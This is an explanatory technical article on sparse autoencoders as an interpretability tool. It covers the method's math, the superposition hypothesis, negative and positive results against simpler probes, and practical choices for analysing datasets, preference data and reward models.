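# Sparse autoencoders as a tool for explaining datasets, reward signals and learned models

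## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a vector (an ordered list of numbers) using a few active units from a much larger set. Training adjusts the network to reconstruct the original vector from those few units as closely as possible. Many of the units match something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Researchers adopted the method to study the inside of language models. They now also use it to describe what a collection of texts contains and what human raters reward, and to study models of proteins, images and purchases.

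A latent is a single unit of a sparse autoencoder. The dictionary is the full set of latents, together with the direction each one adds to the reconstructed vector. A concept is a property of an input that someone can state in words and a reader can check. Many papers use "feature" for both latents and concepts, which can confuse readers because a latent is a number the network computes, and people have to test whether it tracks any concept.

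### Vectors that mix concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a vector of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small language model in which these vectors have 512 entries. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, such as a review or an abstract. Embedding models give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, so a search engine can match a query to documents that share none of its words.

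The individual entries are hard to interpret. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that in an embedding, each concept is spread over many entries and each entry contributes to many concepts. Single neurons inside a language model also often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

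The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little overlap between them. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present makes others look faintly present too. Interference is low if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

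In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

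*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which one number stores two concepts. The first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive total means the first is present and a negative total means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in one text out of 20, that happens in one text out of 400, whereas a network that stored only the first concept and always assumed the second was absent would be wrong in one text out of 20. Reading the concepts back requires a rule that cuts off at zero. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each concept, however rare the two are.

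None of this proves that large language models work the same way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since they have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the concepts' directions don't overlap. Some neurons may even be interpretable without a dictionary, a possibility to consider with the tests against simpler alternatives. The hypothesis matters less for describing data than one might think, because dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions even without superposition,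 as Barez and colleagues also point out.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input, often many times wider, and allows only a few units in that layer to be active at once. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a dataset may span a great many concepts, while any one sentence or image contains very few.

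The network has two steps. The encoder turns the input vector x into a list of activations z, one per latent:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E belongs to one latent, and multiplying that row by x measures how far x points in the row's direction. The vector b adds an offset for each latent, usually a negative one if the latent is to be zero most of the time. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is zero unless x points far enough in its row's direction to overcome the offset.

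The decoder then builds x̂, an approximation of x:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector c.

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make a loss as small as possible over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations of all m latents multiplied by a number λ that sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every column of D would halve the L1 penalty without changing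 x̂ or increasing sparsity. Developers usually prevent this by fixing each column's length at 1.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, and its loss does not measure whether people can understand the latents. Readable latents are a by-product of sparsity, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* as an imperfect proxy for interpretability.

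### A vector rebuilt by hand

This example uses the vector x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) and a dictionary of five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, that c is zero, and that training has produced the offsets below.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.20 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | −2.00 | 0 |
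| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.56 | −2.00 | 0 |

The match for latent 4, for instance, is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.00. Two latents, 3 and 4, stay active. The decoder adds 0.45 times direction 3 to 1.95 times direction 4 and gets x̂ = (1.17, 1.56, 0.45). The differences from x are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and their squares sum to 0.005. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.45 + 1.95) = 0.24, so the loss is 0.005 + 0.24 = 0.245.

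Latents 1, 2 and 3 could also have rebuilt x with zero error, using activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5, but the penalty would be 0.33, making the total loss higher than with latents 3 and 4 alone. If latent 4 responds to complaints and latent 3 to mentions of a price, the three opaque numbers in x can be read as a strong complaint with some mention of price.

The L1 penalty also has a flaw called shrinkage, which makes activations a little too small. In the example, latents 3 and 4 would rebuild x exactly with activations of 0.5 and 2, but the loss would then be 0.25, slightly worse than 0.245.

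### Measuring and controlling sparsity

Two numbers summarise how a dictionary performs. L0 is the number of active latents for an input, usually averaged over many inputs; in the example it is 2. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

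An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average vector every time. If the inputs lie at an average squared distance of 2 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.6, the explained variance is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

Allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the representation less sparse. Good scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a dictionary with unlimited latents assigns one to every possible vector. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but we would learn nothing from it. Even large dictionaries lose information that matters to the model. When the same group trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the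 activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran the model on the reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Most newer designs differ in how they decide which latents may be active. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This removes the L1 penalty from the loss and so avoids the shrinkage it causes. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated text can use more latents than a simple one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders. This design learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient.

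The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the input on its own. The latents in the smallest dictionaries then have to cover broad concepts, which counters the tendency of large dictionaries to split general concepts into narrower ones or miss some cases of them. The design can be combined with activation rules such as BatchTopK.

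### Preference data and reward models

Much of the work described below concerns human feedback. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a rater chose. A reward model is trained on these pairs to give any response a score. Developers then use the scores to train a language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A quirk in the raters' choices can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the language model's behaviour.

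The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

probability that the rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The probability it gives to the rater choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it, and a score of 1.5 means little without another response to compare it with.

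A reward model outputs a single score without reasons, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary offers a way to look for them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on latents, which its developers sorted by whether their activity rises or falls with human preference. Among the latents whose activity rises, one responds to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication.

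Sorting of this kind can show that a concept occurs in the responses (a presence claim) and that it goes along with the raters' choices (a prediction claim). It does not by itself show that changing the concept would change the score a model gives (a reliance claim). For example, raters might favour structured answers because those answers are more often correct. Structure would then predict their choices even if they cared only about correctness.

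### From images to feedback data

The idea behind sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience and signal processing. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed photographs of natural scenes into sparse sums of learned patterns. Barez and colleagues recount that these patterns aligned surprisingly well with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. Methods of that generation usually had to search for the best combination of patterns for each new input. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single calculation, which makes it practical to process the enormous number of vectors a language model produces.

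Dictionaries for language models appeared in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues had one language model describe each latent from the text that activated it, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. By this measure, the latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the components found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. They also removed the contribution of a latent that responded to apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". This is evidence that this model relies on at least this latent.

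In 2024 O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on embeddings of whole texts, using about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They found latents for scientific topics, as well as some for humorous writing and for critiques of theories. Because these latents describe whole documents instead of single points in a text, they are often more convenient than latents trained on token activations for sorting through many documents.

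In 2025 researchers began using dictionaries to study data itself. Peng and colleagues describe two such projects by their co-author Rajiv Movva and others. In the first, the researchers looked for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets, and in the second, for concepts that predict which response a human rater prefers.

In 2023, researchers used text to activate the model they wanted to explain. These later projects instead use a model to analyze data it did not produce. A language model in this role, called a reader model, processes forum posts, customer reviews or another system's answers, and the dictionary turns its activations into a list of candidate concepts. If a latent for sarcasm is active on a forum post, that is a reason to check the post for sarcasm, but it reveals nothing about what happened inside the person or model that wrote it.

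## Deciding whether the question suits a sparse autoencoder

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on thousands of pairs of chat responses, each labelled with the response a rater chose. An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on the responses and finds a latent that is active on many responses with emojis. The analyst might make three kinds of claim, each of which needs evidence beyond the latent itself: a presence claim (the responses contain emojis), a prediction claim (emojis predict which response raters choose) or a reliance claim (the reward model scores a response higher because of its emojis).

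### Presence, prediction and reliance

The evidence for a presence claim is in the texts. A short script can count emojis, but for a concept such as sarcasm, a person or an LLM judge (a language model asked whether a stated concept is present in a text) has to read the texts. A latent that seems to track emojis may instead track exclamation marks or a chatty tone that often comes with emojis.

A prediction claim also needs the raters' labels, and it has to hold on pairs that were not used to find the pattern. If the analyst tests 10,000 latents unrelated to the raters' choices and accepts any result with a one-in-20 probability of arising by chance, about 500 will pass. Even if the pattern holds on new pairs, raters may just like friendly answers, which happen to contain more emojis.

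Showing that a particular model relies on a feature requires an intervention. For example, the analyst can add emojis to some responses and remove them from others, without changing any words, and see whether the reward model's scores change. If the dictionary describes the reward model's own activations, the analyst can also change the corresponding latent's activation inside the model. With a dictionary for a separate reader model, the analyst can only edit the texts.

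Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text, to push its output towards a concept. Experiments suggest that the latents that detect a concept are often not the ones that make a model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied latents in Google's open Gemma 2 language models. They gave each latent an input score, which measures how well the tokens that activate it match the tokens its direction promotes, and an output score, which measures how much amplifying it makes the model produce those tokens. Few latents scored high on both. One was active on the word "primary", but when it was strongly amplified, the model only repeated "school". Another had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)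 also reports that choosing latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it.

### Negative results on known concepts

In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on concepts the researchers had chosen beforehand. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect something. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text they took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on these raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They compared these with logistic regression on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder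 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

When many methods are compared, one will often score best by luck. The study therefore compared two hypothetical practitioners, one who can choose only among the baselines and one who can also choose latents. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and is then scored on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than the first. Latents brought no gain on average when examples were few or one answer was rare. They also did worse than plain logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

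A latent for the phrase "living room" failed in this last way, tracking the English phrase more than the idea. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Latents at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised that to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

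Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four places, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts with each concept, giving 144 training examples per concept once the researchers had added texts without it. For steering, an LLM judge rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are some of the averages:

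| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

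Choosing the latent with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering, which is another sign that whether a concept is present and whether the model relies on it need separate tests. It also suggests that bad labels caused much of the poor detection score. The 500 concepts were automatic labels of latents in the dictionaries under test, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to those labels. Still, a latent chosen this way has little advantage as a detector, because finding it takes 144 labelled examples and it then performs about as well as counting words.

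In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe training classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a concept that matters for safety. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. A linear classifier on raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents did worse, and combinations of about 20 latents fitted the training prompts well but were distinctly worse on the new ones, although the team had expected them to generalise better. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The dictionary itself causes some of the loss, since a linear classifier on the reconstructed activations scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower than one on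 the originals.

The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of results from several groups, known faults in dictionaries and its own test. It still expected the method to help with puzzling model behaviour and faulty datasets. In December 2025 it released dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, though Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research remains a lower priority. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains the release as a response to a surge of work that uses sparse autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

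### The argument for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues point out that in the large studies with negative results, the researchers named the concept first and then tried to detect or produce it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as "what do raters prefer?" The answer can be a familiar concept. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

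A sparse autoencoder is likely to do worse than simpler methods when the concept is already known. Its dictionary loses some of the information in the activations, so a classifier trained on the activations themselves should usually do better if it has enough good examples. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so it is hard to find a better way to get a poem about baseball than asking for one. However, a sparse autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts without the labelled examples a classifier needs or the subject a prompt needs.

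Peng and colleagues give two main examples: the headline study by Movva and others, which used a method called HypotheSAEs, and work at Anthropic by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. Lindsey's team used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. They found that after a first line ending in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and they didn't have to guess the word beforehand to find it. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and interventions on the model then supported that explanation.

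A bad latent also does much less harm in discovery than in detection, because the analyst can test the concept it suggests without using its activations. Suppose the emoji latent misses a third of the responses with emojis. It would be a poor detector, but it could still lead the analyst to think of emojis, count them with a script and compare the counts with the raters' choices. For a concept such as sarcasm, an LLM judge can mark the texts instead.

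The check also catches wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the texts for researchers' names would soon have exposed the error. The check doesn't help with concepts the dictionary has missed, because an analyst may never think to count emojis, for example, if no latent tracks them.

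### How well the distinction fits the evidence

The division between known and unknown concepts fits the large studies well, but some smaller results fit it less neatly. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences and whose activity conflicted with some labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The latent was often right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. This was a discovery, but logistic regression on the raw activations picked out many of the same errors. In another dataset, latents revealed that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones, and logistic regression led to the same finding.

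A sparse autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues at DeepMind find a flaw in their data. A latent for question marks showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team was not sure it would have noticed this with linear classifiers alone. It fixed the data before running its comparison, so the linear classifier's near-perfect result was partly due to the sparse autoencoder it outperformed.

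In all these cases the researchers already had labels, so they could train an ordinary classifier and study what it had learned. Without labels, the natural alternative is to have a language model read the texts and propose concepts. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that sparse autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations. Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs outperformed prompting a language model, but that comparison dates from 2025 and needs repeating with newer models.

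Sparse autoencoders have also succeeded on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues themselves cite several examples. Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores and repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B. Scores rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The new scores are not far below LoRA's (0.602 and 0.580), but only about half of prompting's (1.075 and 1.072). The new averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, so a developer who needs a particular concept can't tell from them whether a usable latent exists.

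Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's steering performance by matching latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Latents chosen only for this match, with no test of their effect on output, still steered surprisingly well, so a latent that detects a concept well can sometimes steer well too. But they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, which shows which concepts a dictionary handles well. Finding those concepts is closer to discovery than to acting on a concept chosen beforehand.

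*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire's account of its own work, describes the most practical success, a filter for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect users, the developers trained the filter only on synthetic messages. On real messages, classifiers on latents held up better than classifiers on raw activations, the opposite of what Kantamneni's and DeepMind's teams had found with shifted data. Goodfire suggests that a larger shift, a smaller dictionary and the Japanese text may explain the difference. The filter cost 10 to 500 times less than LLM judges of similar accuracy, but the saving comes from using a small model, so classifiers on raw activations offer it too. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched the filter on one measure of personal information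 caught and beat it on another.

Some researchers think the important problems mostly involve known concepts, such as deception or harmful requests, which developers already know they want to detect. Peng and colleagues answer with a list of open questions, such as which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, or what information from court hearings judges use when they set bail. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, took a middle position in comments on the DeepMind post, attributing only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated. Marks saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. In one experiment, Marks's group stopped a classifier of short biographies from using gender as a cue, without any labels for gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well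 too, and Marks accepts that this weakens the experiment's support for the method.

Marks's point is a reason to ask whether one can get labelled examples of a concept, as well as whether one can name it. Usually one can get them. The examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, so a full training set for one concept cost less than a cent. A script, judge or ordinary classifier is the better place to start for emojis, sarcasm or almost anything else that a reader can recognise in a text. A sparse autoencoder is worth using when nobody can yet say what to look for, or when they can say it but can't find examples that separate it from everything else. Once the autoencoder has given the analyst a candidate concept, they can go back to the simpler tools.

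| Question | Tool to try first | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Do the responses contain emojis, or sarcasm? | A script for emojis, an LLM judge or classifier for sarcasm | People read a sample |
| What do the responses contain that nobody thought to look for? | A sparse autoencoder | A person or LLM judge looks for each suggested concept in the texts |
| Do emojis predict the raters' choices? | Emoji counts and a regression | The pattern holds on new pairs, allowing for length and tone |
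| What predicts the raters' choices? | A sparse autoencoder, compared with a language model's suggestions | A judge marks each concept in new pairs, and the pattern holds there |
| Does the reward model favour emojis? | Pairs of responses that differ only in their emojis | The score changes consistently |
| What does the reward model respond to? | A sparse autoencoder on its activations | Changing the concept in the text, or the latent in the model, changes the score |
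| How can developers make a chat model use fewer emojis? | Prompting or fine-tuning | Emojis become rarer and the answers stay good |

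## Choosing a representation and a dictionary

An analyst with a collection of texts has to decide which vectors to give a sparse autoencoder and where to get the dictionary. Most projects either apply an existing dictionary to a reader model's activations at every token, or compute a single embedding for each text and train a small new dictionary on those embeddings.

### Two routes from texts to latents

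Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the first route in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their reader model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents that Goodfire had already trained on the model's layer-50 activations from a large set of chatbot conversations. Llama processes a document, and the encoder turns the layer-50 vector at each token into 65,536 latent activations, most of them zero. The researchers keep each latent's highest activation in the document. The resulting SAE embedding is a single list of 65,536 numbers for the whole document, and Goodfire's labels give a likely meaning for most of these numbers.

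HypotheSAEs, the method behind the headline study, takes the second route. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use an OpenAI model to give each text an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then train a dictionary on the embeddings of the dataset they want to study. The encoder produces one list of activations per text, so there are no per-token activations to combine, but the latents start without labels.

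With preference data, the analyst wants to know how two responses differ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the embedding of response B from that of response A and trains a dictionary on the differences. The dictionary has 32 latents, four of which are active for an average pair. The subtraction should remove much of what the two responses share, such as their topic, before training begins. In the headline study, the researchers instead trained on single headlines and subtracted the activations afterwards.

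Training on differences requires a change to the encoder. A standard encoder replaces negative values with zero, so a zero from an emoji latent could mean neither response has emojis or response B has more. Dictionaries trained with this encoder learned two latents for the same concept, one for each response. Movva and Milli's team therefore allowed negative activations. A positive value then means response A shows more of the concept, and a negative value means response B does.

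### What decides between the routes

An existing dictionary needs no training data, so an analyst can apply it to a small collection. Jiang and colleagues often worked with about 1,000 texts. The training sets for HypotheSAEs ranged from about 8,000 Wikipedia articles to 200,000 restaurant reviews.

Long texts are a problem for embeddings because a speech gets the same 1,536 numbers as a headline. HypotheSAEs split long congressional speeches into ten-sentence excerpts and used at most five from each. A reader model has a separate vector for every token, so it can represent a detail wherever it occurs, but longer texts take more compute.

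Some latents seem to track information that embeddings lose. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 chatbot responses to train classifiers that predict, from a response's embedding, whether a given latent is active. Among latents of similar frequency, some were much easier to predict than others. The easy ones included latents for religious ceremonies and renewable energy, and the hard ones included latents for web addresses and command-line arguments. Labels were about equally accurate in both groups, so poor latent quality doesn't explain the difference. The pattern has exceptions, and a classifier can fail even when the embedding contains the information. Still, the result is a reason to prefer the token-level route for small details and specific turns of phrase.

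Using embeddings is cheaper than running a 70-billion-parameter model over every token, although the analyst can reuse the model's activations for later questions. A complete HypotheSAEs run on embeddings of 114,000 speech excerpts took 18 minutes, including training the dictionary on one graphics processor, and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices.

An existing dictionary also works best on texts that resemble its training data. In Jiang and colleagues' search tests, Goodfire's dictionary did better on chatbot responses, reasoning traces and the Pile (a large mixed collection of text) than on biology abstracts or short stories. Labels account for part of this gap, since new labels written from chat and Pile texts improved results on similar datasets. For a specialised field, a dictionary trained on the field's own documents avoids the mismatch.

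However, an existing dictionary is independent of the data under study. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats such a dictionary as a set of hypotheses already generated by training on an outside corpus. These hypotheses can't have been fitted to chance patterns in the new dataset, although testing thousands of them will still produce some false positives. The same latents also apply to every dataset. Movva and Milli's team instead trained a separate dictionary for each of seven preference datasets. To compare preferences across them, the team therefore needed an LLM judge to mark 10,000 pairs in each dataset for a chosen set of concepts.

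### Choosing the reader or embedding model

A larger reader model helps less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues compared the dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B with one for Llama 3.1 8B. To the best of their knowledge, the two dictionaries had the same design, size and type of training data. They used 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. For each of 100 randomly sampled latents, a language model wrote a new label from ten documents that activated the latent and ten that didn't. An LLM judge then decided which of the texts matched the label.

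The researchers scored the agreement between latent and judge with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts activating the latent that match the label) and recall (the share of matching texts that activate it). The median F1 was significantly higher for the 70B model on GPT-5's answers, which resemble the dictionaries' training data, but barely changed on the abstracts and the Pile. When the researchers kept the original labels instead, the 70B scores were similar across all three sources, and the 8B scores were also fairly stable but more spread out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better scores will require changes to sparse autoencoders. However, they sampled only latents active in more than 10% of the texts, so the test provides little evidence about rare concepts.

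The number of latents may matter more than the size of the model reading the text. When Jiang and colleagues ran search tests with Gemma 2 models, larger models and larger dictionaries both helped, but dictionary size had the greater effect. They also planted correlations in a set of texts, such as Croatian text with many emojis. A Gemma dictionary with about 16,000 latents recovered none of them and had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label. One with about 65,000 recovered some, but with much more noise than the Llama dictionary. An analyst who can't run a 70B model should therefore look for a smaller model with a large dictionary.

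For the second route, there is some evidence that the embedding model matters little. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of one preference dataset with a different, open embedding model and found similar latents. But they show only five matched pairs, and some of the matches are loose. One pairs a latent for withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts with a latent for brief answers that lack detail.

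### Pooling tokens into one vector

Pooling combines the activations at separate tokens into one value per latent. Consider the four-word review "Soup arrived cold, idiot", with each word as one token and three latents that track food, complaints and insults:

| Latent | Soup | arrived | cold | idiot | Binary | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
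| Complaint | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Insult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |

The maximum ranks the insult latent first and the food latent last, while the mean and the sum reverse that order. Binary pooling records only whether a latent was active, so all three latents tie.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens, so both rank the latents of one document in the same order. But they can rank two documents differently on the same latent. Suppose a polite 40-word review has a food activation of 1 at every word. Its sum is 40 and its mean is 1, so it ranks above the first review on food by the sum and below it by the mean. The mean also dilutes brief events. If the 40-word review contained one insult with an activation of 6, its mean insult activation would be 0.15, while its maximum would be 6.

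Max pooling and binary pooling are good at catching brief events, but they catch errors just as easily. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, binary pooling will mark it as present in about 1% of 100-token texts and 18% of 2,000-token texts. A comparison between short and long documents could then show a difference that comes only from their length.

In experiments, the best method has varied by task. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents for document search, reports that the sum did slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because it counts repeated weak activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling methods for a model's raw activations. The maximum worked best for social and governance topics, while the vector at the last token, which the model computes with access to the whole text, worked best for environmental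 topics. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), binary values did better than word counts and than classifiers on raw activations, though keeping only the strongest latents at each token sometimes did better still.

Which representation to start with usually depends on the question. Binary values work well for counting documents that contain a concept, the maximum for finding rare events, and the sum or mean for themes that run through a text. Jiang and colleagues start from the maximum. They convert it to binary values to compare datasets, but keep the full values for search.

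### Choosing the number of latents

An analyst who trains a new dictionary has to choose M, the total number of latents, and K, the number active for each text. Raising either gives more specific latents, but some may be redundant or impossible to interpret. Movva and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews. With M = 16 and K = 4, one latent might respond to any mention of price. With M = 32, there might be separate latents for high and low prices. Raising K to 8 as well might add niche latents, such as one for the number of exclamation marks.

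For HypotheSAEs, the researchers tried different powers of two and kept the settings whose latents best predicted the target on validation data:

| Texts | Training examples | M | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, 5 target topics | about 8,000 | 32 | 4 |
| Wikipedia articles, 15 target topics | about 8,000 | 64 | 4 |
| Congressional bills | about 17,000 | 64 | 4 |
| Headlines (two dictionaries) | 8,800 pairs | 256 and 32 | 8 and 4 |
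| Restaurant reviews | 200,000 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Congressional speeches | 114,000 excerpts | 4,096 | 32 |

Researchers used the largest dictionaries for the largest datasets, but the best size also depended on the question. For the same Wikipedia articles, the best dictionary was twice as large when the target covered 15 topics instead of five. For headlines, the researchers combined a large and a small dictionary, because a large one alone may have only narrow latents.

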